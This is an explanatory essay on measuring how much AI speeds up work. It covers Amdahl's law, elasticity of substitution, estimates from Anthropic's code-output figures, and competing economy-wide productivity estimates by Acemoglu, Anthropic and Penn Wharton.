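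The law still applies before full automation, and the two sides disagreed little about that period. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but expect research to go only 5 times faster because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss them and plan new ones. Inverting the law with a speedup of 5 and k = 100 would imply that coding takes up 81% of research, but they don't claim this. They reach the 5 by multiplying guesses about how abundant coding labor would help a company use its computers better, for example by running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste a run.

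The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since moved somewhat toward Newman's position on this stage. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller speedups before then. In October 2026, METR's assessors found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, an increase small enough to fit either view.

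Newman proposes a better test, which is to track how many research activities AI speeds up and by how much. Modest gains across a steadily growing range of activities would count against the bottleneck argument, while large gains confined to the same few activities, with people supervising as much as ever, would support it.

### The least work that must stay human

Amdahl's law caps the speedup from AI at 4x if at least 25% of work has to stay human, and at 10x if at least 10% does. According to a 2026 argument, nobody has measured this minimum share, and people who quote such caps have taken them from studies of how workers currently spend their time.

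In a 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 57 physicians observed for 430 hours spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. If only the time with patients had to stay human, AI could speed up the day by at most a factor of 3.7. But this cap is uncertain, because the observers recorded what physicians did and not how much of it was necessary. If half of the time with patients is spent face to face only out of custom, the cap rises to 7.4. If instead half of the records and desk work is pointless and a clinic could drop it without AI, patients take up 36% of the remaining day, and AI can speed that day up by at most a factor of 2.8.

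Amdahl's own estimate supports the skeptics. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in 1967 programs had to run one after another, mostly to manage data. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it to a third of its size, so parallel computing could make programs at most five to seven times faster. By the late 1980s, researchers were running programs on massively parallel machines with very high efficiency, largely because they used bigger problems, in which the fixed part mattered less. Amdahl's formula was right, but the share he put into it described the programs people ran in 1967.

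Some trials have put an upper limit on the minimum. When people with AI do equally good work in less time, the minimum is no higher than the time they spent. In Noy and Zhang's trial, writers took 40% less time with ChatGPT and got better grades, so those tasks needed at most 60% of the original time. Stewart and colleagues' trial gives a limit of 73% for editing an app design, at least for the people who finished. Similar evidence exists for many narrow tasks, though not for whole occupations.

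Such trials can show that the minimum is low enough for a certain speedup, but not that it is too high for a larger one, since someone may later do the same work in less time. The remedy proposed in the 2026 argument, comparing many organizations to find the one that uses the least human time for a given result, has the same problem. If the best clinic in a sample used 15% of the usual time per patient, that would prove that a speedup of 6.7 is possible, but it wouldn't rule out a speedup of 10.

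Rules that require a person don't set a firm minimum either. If AI reads the scans but a radiologist must sign every report, signing might take six seconds of what used to be a ten-minute job. That is 1% of the time, so the rule would cap the speedup at 100. That cap would hardly matter to an economist estimating growth over the next decade, but a similar rule in AI research would prevent the speedups of 250 and 2,000 in AI 2027.

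A more direct approach is to imagine a much more capable AI and see what people still have to do. METR (2026) has started doing this by simulating work with models that can carry out 200-hour tasks. This can reveal activities that barely appear in today's time records, such as deciding which 200-hour task is worth doing.

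## Allowing for work that shifts between tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same mix of tasks with AI as without it. This is why it gave a share of 69% for the engineer in METR's more extreme example, whose output became 2.24 times as valuable, even though pull requests had taken up only 50% of the engineer's day. Forecasters who start from a gain in value need a formula that lets the mix change.

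### A formula with substitution

Such a formula includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. In Kwa's examples, left and right shoes have a σ of 0 because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Butter and margarine have a high σ because they can replace each other.

Economists usually combine different kinds of work with a CES production function, in which σ stays constant. If people divide their time to get the most value, the function gives

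U = [f × k^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here f is the share of pre-AI time that went to the tasks AI speeds up, k is the speedup on those tasks, and U is the uplift in value. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the formula for two kinds of task. Its best-known special cases are:

- **σ = 0** gives U = 1/((1 − f) + f/k), which is Amdahl's law. People need both kinds of work in fixed proportions, so the mix never changes.
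- **σ = 1** gives U = k^f, the Cobb-Douglas case. (The general formula divides by zero here, but its result approaches k^f as σ approaches 1.) People keep dividing their time as they did before AI.
- **σ = 2** gives U = (1 − f) + f × k, the average speedup weighted by pre-AI hours. People move time toward the faster tasks.
- **As σ goes to infinity**, U approaches k, because people drop everything except the faster tasks.

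The formula also predicts how people shift their time between tasks. The ratio of time spent on tasks AI speeds up to time spent on everything else changes by a factor of k^(σ−1). Suppose AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times faster. If σ is 2, the ratio grows fivefold, from 10:90 to 50:90, and the faster tasks take 36% of the day. If σ is 0, the ratio shrinks fivefold, to 2:90, and they take about 2%.

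This makes it important to know when someone measured the time share. Cunningham calculates the gain from a 5x speedup on 10% of a person's time, with the 10% measured either before or after AI:

| σ | Gain if the 10% is from before AI | Gain if the 10% is from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

A forecaster who took the 10% from current timesheets, used it as f and assumed a σ of 2 would estimate a gain of 40% when the true gain was 8.7%. The timing of the timesheets matters unless σ is 1.

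Cunningham's own working day is an extreme example. Suppose Cunningham uses ChatGPT for five minutes a day to do literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand, a speedup of about 100. The day now seems to contain 16 hours of work. But if Cunningham also spent five minutes a day on literature reviews before ChatGPT, σ is 1, f is about 1%, and value rises by a factor of 100^0.01, or about 5%.

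### Solving for the share

Solving the formula for f gives

f = (U^(σ−1) − 1) / (k^(σ−1) − 1)

or, when σ is 1, f = ln U / ln k. For the engineer, U is 2.24, k is 5 and σ is 1, so f is 50%, the correct share.

Usually nobody knows σ, and the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose workers report that AI has doubled the value of what they produce and makes them five times as fast at the tasks it helps with.

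| σ | Share of pre-AI time on the affected tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 25% |

The share falls as σ rises because people who can easily shift their time get more value from a speedup on a small part of their work. A forecaster who uses Amdahl's law assumes a σ of 0 and gets the largest share in the table.

This choice arises only for uplift in value. Uplift on old tasks applies to a fixed list of work, so Amdahl's law is the right formula whatever σ is.

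Treating k as infinite, the common shortcut with Amdahl's law, doesn't work well for uplift in value. With a σ of 0.5, an uplift of 2 then implies a share of 29%, compared with 50% under Amdahl's law. With a σ of 1 or more, the formula gives no usable share for a finite uplift, because people could do unlimited amounts of a task that took no time, and the value of their work would grow without limit.

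### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Kwa used the CES formula to estimate an uplift from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The 8x figure is an average over everyone who contributes code, so the median contributor's figure may be different.

Kwa assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. In the Cobb-Douglas case, researchers still spend half their time coding, so producing 8 times the code means they code 8 times as fast. The uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is a serial labor acceleration, and AI progress would speed up by less because it also depends on computing power.

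The assumption that researchers spent half their time coding is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and Kwa is quite unsure about it. The uplift depends heavily on this share. It would be 1.87 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%, and it exceeds 2 only if coding took up more than a third of their time.

The choice of σ turns out to matter much less. Anthropic reported how much code people produced, M, and not how fast they coded, k. The two differ if people changed how much time they spend coding:

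M = k × (coding share after AI ÷ coding share before AI)

Together with the rule for how people move their time, this gives M = k^σ / U^(σ−1). For any assumed σ, a forecaster can then find the k and U that fit an M of 8. If σ is 2, for example, U is (k + 1)/2 and M is k²/U, so k² = 4(k + 1). That gives a coding speedup of 4.8 and an uplift of 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are:

| σ | Implied coding speedup | Coding share after AI | Uplift |
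|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

### Why σ barely matters at this level

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive companion to Kwa's note, attributes the narrow range to two effects that nearly cancel. When σ is above 1, some of the extra code comes from researchers spending more time on coding, so the speedup must be below 8×, but each unit of speedup adds more value because code can replace other work. When σ is below 1, researchers move time away from coding, so the speedup must be above 8×, but the additional code adds less value.

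For values of σ near 1, Kwa derives the approximation

change in ln U ≈ f(1 − f) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term (ln M)²/2 comes from the greater value of a given speedup, and −ln M comes from the smaller speedup that the observed output implies. They cancel when ln M is 2, or when M is e², about 7.39. At an M of 8 the bracket is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 raises the uplift by about 2%. The starting coding share f appears only outside the bracket, so the effects cancel at the same M for teams with a different f.

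The cancellation is a coincidence of Anthropic's figure. The same calculation for other levels of output, still with half of pre-AI time spent coding, gives:

| Code output | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 4.4x | 2.23 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| 8x | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 15x | 3.19 | 3.87 | 4.70 |
| 45x | 3.68 | 6.71 | 12.2 |

The last row is no longer hypothetical. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that Anthropic's daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this measures code volume, not an equivalent gain in productivity. Even if every line were as valuable as before, the figure would be consistent with an uplift between about 4 and 12, so Kwa's method no longer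 gives a precise answer without an estimate of σ.

### Why σ cannot be zero

With a σ of 0, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they spent half their week coding before AI and coding now took no time, they could double their other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. To use 8 times as much code, they would have to have spent at least 87.5% of their time coding before AI.

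Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5. Lower values would require people to code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time well and concludes that code can substitute for other work to some extent. A commenter on the note pointed out that someone who is sure it can't could instead conclude from the same data that researchers are writing too much code. The 8x figure rules out a σ of 0 only if people wouldn't write code they have no use for.

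Amdahl's law still holds for the researchers' old mix of tasks. If they code 8 times as fast, that mix takes 56% of the time it used to, an uplift of 1.78 and a time saving of 44%. The saving falls from 48% to 40% as σ rises from 0.5 to 2. A forecaster who instead put the 2.83 into Amdahl's law, with k infinite, would get an automated share of 65%, which is more than the entire share of time the researchers had spent coding.

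### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that an expensive training run depends on, so Kwa also models low-stakes and high-stakes code separately. In this model, researchers still spend half their time coding, but the two kinds of code are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. The speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27x speedup on low-stakes code would mean a 3x speedup on high-stakes code.

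Suppose researchers split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI. To produce 8 times as many lines in total, they must be 22.6 times as fast at low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code. They then spend only about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, but still write about 12 times as much of it, along with about 4 times as much high-stakes code. The total code is worth 6.2 times as much as before, and the uplift is the square root of that, 2.49.

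| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Uplift in Kwa's note | Uplift with consistent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

Kwa considers shares below 30% or above 90% implausible and so puts the uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. Lower shares would require a speedup of more than 45x on low-stakes code, and higher shares would leave too little time for careful work such as code review and large experiments.

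The 2.33 is too low under the model's own assumptions. In that row, AI would let researchers write 7 times as much of each kind of code in the same coding time. Yet under Kwa's formula, the mix they choose instead is worth only 5.4 times as much as the old code, so they would have done better to keep the old mix. This happens because the formula gives high-stakes code more weight than the pre-AI division of time implies. Measuring each kind of code relative to its pre-AI quantity fixes the problem and gives the values in the last column, which range from 2.40 to 2.76. Kwa's conclusion that the uplift is above 2 still holds.

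### Whether the new lines are worth as much

All these estimates treat a new line of code as worth as much as an old one. Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is below 2 only if output grew by less than 4x, which would mean that more than half of the apparent output is padding or otherwise worthless.

**Verbosity** could account for much of that. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial worked on issues both with and without AI, and they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). Kwa uses 1.83 as a rough central estimate. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. With that figure, the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, or 1.92 to 2.06 with consistent weights.

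Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the 8x by much more than a factor of 2. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and 5.8 times in early 2026. Kwa says the newer models aren't much wordier, so most of the later growth must have another cause. This argument is weaker if researchers stop reading the code, and Kwa accepts that very fast coding could leave them no time to read it and that the code could then become bloated.

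One commenter on the note thought that AI writes 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps 50% to 100% more if the count includes instruction files for the AI and low-quality tests nobody would otherwise have written. That commenter also expected people to trim AI-written code less in research than in products. One suggestion in the comments was to measure verbosity directly by having AI delete as many useless lines as possible from samples of human and AI code, without changing what the code does, and comparing how much each sample shrank.

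**Barely useful code** is a separate problem, because even a compact program can have little value. Kwa lists examples from METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such work resembles the Cadillac tasks that inflate uplift on new tasks. Anthropic gives a more useful example, in which Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it.

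Kwa replies that the CES formula already allows for some of this, because extra code adds less and less value when σ is low. The code's value also has a lower limit. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a low-value task and they choose to do it, the code they produce in an hour must be worth at least an hour of their time. That code would have taken 25 hours to write by hand, so it is worth at least 4% as much as the code they would otherwise have written in 25 hours. But 4% is low enough that a large volume of such code could account for much of the 8x.

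A commenter argued that most of the new code is of little use for AI research because it goes into products such as Claude Code, though writing it can still be rational for the company since it wins customers. Another commenter, who builds software with agents, said the main bottleneck was now coming up with good product ideas. With agents, the team could test more ideas at lower cost, but it found good ones about as often as before.

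**Poor use of time** would make higher output weaker evidence of higher value. People may write code because it has become fun, or because their company encourages it. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI partly explains why developers in METR's early trial misjudged its effect, and Anthropic's staff don't share that inexperience. But Kwa also thinks enjoyment could well lead people to spend too much time on code, and that this problem grows as AI gets faster. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, but a commenter suspected that the number encourages them anyway because it is so easy to see and so often in the headlines.

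**A change in who is counted** could raise the average amount of code per contributor without anyone writing more. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months as active. Suppose half of its contributors merged 100 lines a day and the other half merged 10. If the second group stopped contributing, the average would eventually rise from 55 lines to 100. If salespeople started writing code, the average would probably fall. Kwa thinks a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

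Kwa rejects one further possibility, that low-stakes code took up less than a quarter of coding time and AI speeds it up more than 20-fold while barely helping with anything else. Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand, which would be odd if AI barely helped with the rest of their code.

The estimate is too low because it assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also speeds up all other work by a factor of 1.3, the Cobb-Douglas uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

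Overall, Kwa thinks AI coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who worked on the early-2025 trial. Rush finds a 2x uplift for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very low value, Rush estimates that output of real code has grown about 2.5x, which gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also more concerned than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

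The jump to 45x supports Rush's caution. If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in about one quarter. Kwa had expected the exponential trend to reach somewhat over 10x by the end of June. It seems unlikely that researchers became several times more productive that quickly, so a growing share of the new code is probably longer than necessary or barely useful.

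### When output is a better input than speedup

Kwa recommends estimating uplift from code output rather than coding speedup. If a forecaster knew only that people coded 8 times as fast, the uplift would be 2.2 if σ were 0.5 and 4.5 if σ were 2. If the forecaster instead knew only that people produced 8 times as much code, the uplift would be between 2.75 and 2.91 for the same values of σ. Output is more informative because it reflects how people moved their time between tasks, which is evidence of how much they value additional code.

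That advantage holds only if the units of output stay comparable and people choose their work sensibly. Merged lines of code are poor units for comparison. Features or completed experiments, graded for quality, would be better. Output is also most useful as a measure for gains between about 4x and 8x, where the choice of σ changes the estimate by less than 10% either way.

Speedup is the better input when the forecaster wants the share of old work that AI has taken over, because the time saved on the old tasks, f × (1 − 1/k), doesn't depend on σ.

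### Time-use data that would settle σ

If Anthropic published how much of their time researchers spent coding before and after AI, forecasters could calculate σ instead of assuming it. The rule for how people move their time gives

σ = 1 + ln(ratio after ÷ ratio before) / ln k

where each ratio is coding time divided by other time. Suppose researchers went from spending half their time coding to spending a quarter, and produced 8 times as much code. Their coding speedup would be 16, the ratio would have fallen from 1 to 1/3, and σ would be about 0.6. If they now spent three-quarters of their time coding, the speedup would be 5.3 and σ would be about 1.7. An unchanged half would mean a σ of exactly 1.

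The records would have to use the same definition of coding in both periods. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. If only typing counted as coding, that person's coding share would be zero and the formula would fail. Time spent instructing agents and reading their code should also count as coding, because it is the human time that producing code now takes.

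Even good time records would give only an average σ for the change that took place. Cunningham warns against assuming that σ stays constant when speedups are large, citing the example of a technology that turns lead into gold. A small fall in the price of gold would hardly change what people buy, but after a 99% fall they might start making ordinary things out of gold instead of steel. A σ estimated from the small change would not reflect this shift. Similarly, researchers may find new uses for code only once it takes little enough time to write.

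Cunningham would therefore rather trace the whole demand curve for a task. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or they could make AI slightly slower to use. For example, they could require a dull five-minute chore before each task people give to AI, and record which tasks people stop doing. If a five-minute delay makes people drop a task, the task is worth little more to them than the time it takes with AI, however many hours it would take by hand.

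## Weighting tasks by wages to reach the whole economy

To estimate how much work AI has automated across a whole economy, forecasters list the economy's tasks, estimate AI's effect on each one, and decide how much weight to give it. They do this because an uplift measured on AI researchers doesn't apply to cooks, nurses and truck drivers.

### Count, hours or wages

Suppose a small firm needs three tasks done every week, and AI takes over the financial analysis.

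| Task | Hours | Hourly wage | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 20 | $90 | $1,800 |
| Reception | 40 | $25 | $1,000 |
| Cleaning | 40 | $20 | $800 |

AI has automated 33% of the firm's tasks, which account for 20% of its hours and 50% of its wages. Weighting by wages gives the highest share here because AI takes over the best-paid work. It gave the lowest share in the law office, where AI took over a clerk's tasks.

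Counting tasks is the least reliable method, because the result depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Listing floors and windows as separate cleaning tasks would lower the first figure from 33% to 25%. The share of tasks can also be far from the share of working hours. In its January 2026 data, Anthropic found people using Claude for only two of data entry clerks' nine tasks, but one of the two is entering data from documents, which takes up most of the clerks' time. For microbiologists, it found people using Claude for half of the tasks, but not for the laboratory work that takes the most time.

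Hours are the right weight for measuring how much labor AI frees, but wages are better for measuring how much output it adds. This is because an employer will usually pay for another hour of work only if it is worth at least the wage. By that reasoning, an hour of financial analysis adds 4.5 times as much output as an hour of cleaning. The method gives no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

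A task's wage-bill weight is the share of an occupation's time spent on the task, multiplied by the occupation's share of all wages. O*NET doesn't list hours for each task, so Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic had Claude estimate them. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. If programmers earned 1% of all wages, writing and maintaining code would have a weight of 0.23%. This method values every hour in an occupation at the same average wage, so an hour a lawyer spends filing has the same weight as an hour in court.

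### Hulten's theorem

Economists get from these weights to a gain for the whole economy with Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ sum over tasks of (cost share × fraction of cost saved)

If AI cuts the time for the firm's financial analysis by 2%, the firm saves $36 a week, or 1% of its wage bill, which is the task's 50% weight multiplied by 2%. The firm might also rearrange its work to use the faster analysis, but this adds almost nothing when the change is small. If the firm was already dividing its money sensibly, an extra dollar was worth about the same on any task, so moving money between tasks would gain it little.

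The theorem therefore needs no elasticity of substitution for small changes, but the elasticity matters for large ones. The table compares the previous section's gains from a 5x speedup on a tenth of someone's work with the gains from a 1.1x speedup on the same work.

| σ | Gain from a 1.1x speedup | Gain from a 5x speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 0.96% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 40% |

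With a 1.1x speedup, a forecaster can ignore σ. With a 5x speedup, it changes the answer more than fourfold.

Forecasters have extended the theorem to large changes in two ways. Some multiply the cost share by the fraction of time saved, and others multiply it by the natural logarithm of the speedup. The two multipliers are nearly the same for a 10% time saving (0.10 and 0.105) but not for an 80% saving (0.80 and 1.61). Cunningham and Whitfill show that using the logarithm amounts to assuming that people do 1% more of a task whenever its time falls by 1%, which is the case where σ is 1.

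### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It multiplies four numbers:

20% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

The 20% is the share of work exposed to AI, meaning work AI could do, according to ratings of O*NET tasks by Eloundou and colleagues. The 23% is the share of exposed work that would be profitable to automate, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. The 27% is the average saving in labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%.

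The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years, not per year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) emphasizes this and puts the annual gain at 0.07%. That post discussed a draft with a ten-year figure of 0.71%, which Acemoglu later lowered to 0.66%. A further adjustment, for tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from, lowers the figure to 0.55%.

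Two of the inputs are weak. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, and the cost of applying a language model to a task may be very different. If every exposed task were worth automating, Acemoglu's 0.7% would become about 3%. The 27% is the average of two results from early trials, Noy and Zhang's 40% cut in writing time and a 14% increase in the issues call-center workers resolved per hour. (A 14% increase in output per hour is a 12% time saving, but correcting this lowers the average only to 26%.) Both trials used models that are long out of date.

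*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. This is a fair criticism of any estimate based on task shares. Tamkin and McCrory say that their model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

### Anthropic's estimate

Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, sorted them by O*NET task, and had Claude estimate how long each piece of work would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The work would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a fivefold speedup. Time savings ranged from about 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports. They counted tasks that didn't appear in the sample as having no gain.

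METR condenses the calculation to

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 17%

where 0.11 is the wage-bill weight of the tasks for which people regularly use Claude. If the whole economy took ten years to adopt AI to this extent, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Software developers would account for 19% of the gain and general managers for about 6%. Restaurants, construction and retail would add little, because few of their tasks appear in the data.

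The estimate depends heavily on how many conversations a task must appear in before it counts. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations, it counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200, a cutoff it chose because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8% a year. Lowering the cutoff to 15 raised the estimate to roughly 5% a year. With a speedup of 5, that would mean a wage-bill weight of about 31% instead of 11%. Some cutoff makes sense, because a few conversations in a million can show that someone has tried AI on a task without showing that the occupation relies on it, but the data don't show where the cutoff should be.

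The time estimates are also rough. On a set of software tasks with recorded completion times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's estimates leave out the time people spend checking or finishing the work after the conversation ends.

### Where the gap arises

Acemoglu's 0.7% is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), while Anthropic's 17% is a gain in labor productivity, which also includes the effect of the extra investment that higher TFP brings. Multiplying the 17% by labor's share of income, about 60%, gives a TFP gain of about 11% over ten years, still about 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

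| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4x |
| Time saved on that work | 27% | 80% | 3x |
| Gain counted for that saving | 0.27 | 1.61 | a further 2x |
| Labor's share | 57% | 60% | 1.05x |

The third row comes from the choice of formula. Acemoglu multiplies by the fraction of time saved, and Anthropic multiplies by the logarithm of the speedup. This difference doubles the gap even if they agree about what AI can do.

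Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates differ partly because Acemoglu keeps only 23% of the work AI can reach. Anthropic applies no such filter, since people who already use Claude for a task have presumably decided that it is worthwhile. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) attributes the whole gap to the speedup, because it has AI reaching 18–20% of wages in both estimates. Its figures for Anthropic also don't reproduce Anthropic's result, which is that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. A share of 18–20% and speedups of 9 to 12 would add 4 to 5 points a year.

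Adhikari's reasons for the difference in speedups are more convincing. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, while researchers assign the tasks in trials. Claude is estimating its own contribution. The models also improved a great deal between the trials and Anthropic's sample. The first two reasons suggest that 80% is too high, and the third suggests that 27% is too low.

Amdahl's law gives a lower result than Anthropic's 17% from the same inputs. If 11% of work goes five times as fast and people keep doing the same mix of tasks, they need 1 − 0.11 × 0.8, or 91.2%, of the original time. Productivity therefore rises by just under 10% (1 ÷ 0.912). The rest of the 17% comes from assuming that people shift work toward the tasks that AI speeds up.

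With Anthropic's inputs, AI would free 8.8% of the economy's wage-weighted hours at full adoption (11% × 80%). With Acemoglu's, it would free 1.2% (4.6% × 27%). These are shares of work automated, unlike the 17% and the 10%, and they differ by a factor of 7 instead of 15 because the choice between the fraction and the logarithm no longer matters.

### Penn Wharton's estimate

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, follows Acemoglu's method but gets a gain about twice as large. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon estimates that 40% of labor income is exposed to AI and that 23% of exposed work will be automated, which comes to just under 10% of GDP. With initial labor savings of 25%, TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035. Arnon expects the savings to grow to 40% and the affected share of GDP to about 15% over the coming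 decades, raising TFP by 3.7% by 2075.

Arnon's estimate of exposure is double Acemoglu's because they interpret the same ratings differently. The ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks by how much of each one AI could do and gave each category a score.

| Part of the task AI could do | Eloundou and colleagues' score | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
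| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of the task, and dropped tasks with that score because it was not above half. Arnon's weights fit the original definitions better. But much of the estimate depends on whether a task that AI could mostly do counts as 0 or 0.7.

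Arnon's 25% is harder to defend, because the studies behind it measured different things. Arnon lists Noy and Zhang's result as a 40% increase in speed, but they found a 40% cut in time, which is a 67% increase in speed. The list also includes an 8% increase in job applicants' chances of being hired and an 18% increase in the number of new employees who stayed, neither of which is a saving in labor costs.

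Arnon averages over the tasks within each occupation without weighting them by time, and uses wages only when combining occupations. For data entry clerks, this would give the task that fills most of their day the same weight as each of the other eight.

### Anthropic's bounds for different elasticities

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8% a year assumes that σ is 1. In January 2026, Anthropic recalculated the estimate for other values of σ. It varied σ among the tasks within each occupation, then used Hulten's theorem to add up the occupations.

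| σ within occupations | Added labor productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 |

API use gives the lower figure at 0.5 and the higher one at 1.5 because it is concentrated in fewer tasks. Concentration makes bottlenecks worse when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and makes specializing more rewarding when they are easy to substitute.

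Adjusting for Claude's success rate lowers the estimate by 0.6 to 0.8 points when σ is 1, but by only about 0.1 when σ is 0.5. With a low σ, the tasks that AI doesn't help with already limit the gain, so it matters less whether AI makes the other tasks three or five times faster.

The estimate for a σ of 0.5 may be too low because it assumes that people keep dividing their hours among tasks as they did before AI. According to a footnote, Anthropic combines the speedups within an occupation using the exponent (σ − 1)/σ, which gives the gain in output under that assumption. If people instead divide their hours to get the most value, the exponent is σ − 1. At a σ of 0.5, Anthropic's exponent is −1, which turns its formula into Amdahl's law. For an economy treated as a single occupation with 11% of its work sped up fivefold, that formula gives about 0.9 points a year, while using σ − 1 gives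 about 1.25.

The bounds also do not account for bottlenecks between occupations. If software developers become much more productive but the economy needs more nurses, the developers' gain still counts in full under Hulten's theorem.

### One speedup for a whole group of tasks

All of Anthropic's estimates apply the speedup on observed conversations to the entire O*NET task those conversations belong to. METR objects that an O*NET task is a group of tasks. For secretaries, one O*NET task covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements and other documents. Claude may well write a memo from supplied material five times as fast as a person, but this doesn't mean it speeds up everything in that group by as much.

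Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on this entry. Two of those hours go to writing memos, which AI makes five times faster. The other eight go to tracking down figures in the company's systems, which AI doesn't help with. AI saves 1.6 of the ten hours, making the whole entry 1.2 times faster. If the same were true of every entry, AI would be speeding up 2.2% of the economy's work instead of 11%, and the 17% gain would shrink to 3.5%.

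The mistake might not show up in timesheets. If the secretary uses the saved time to write more memos, the entry still shows ten hours a week, and every memo in the conversation data still shows a fivefold speedup. METR points out that with enough of this shifting within groups, a speedup of any size on observed tasks is consistent with almost no gain in value. METR thinks this problem probably makes Anthropic's estimate too high, although weighting by pre-AI tasks would normally make an estimate a lower bound on uplift in value.

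Tamkin and McCrory had stated that their method assumes Claude's time estimates are reliable averages over all instances of a task. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in January 2026, before METR published its objection. It could match a conversation to the O*NET task of giving a lecture, but couldn't tell whether the teacher then spent less time lecturing.

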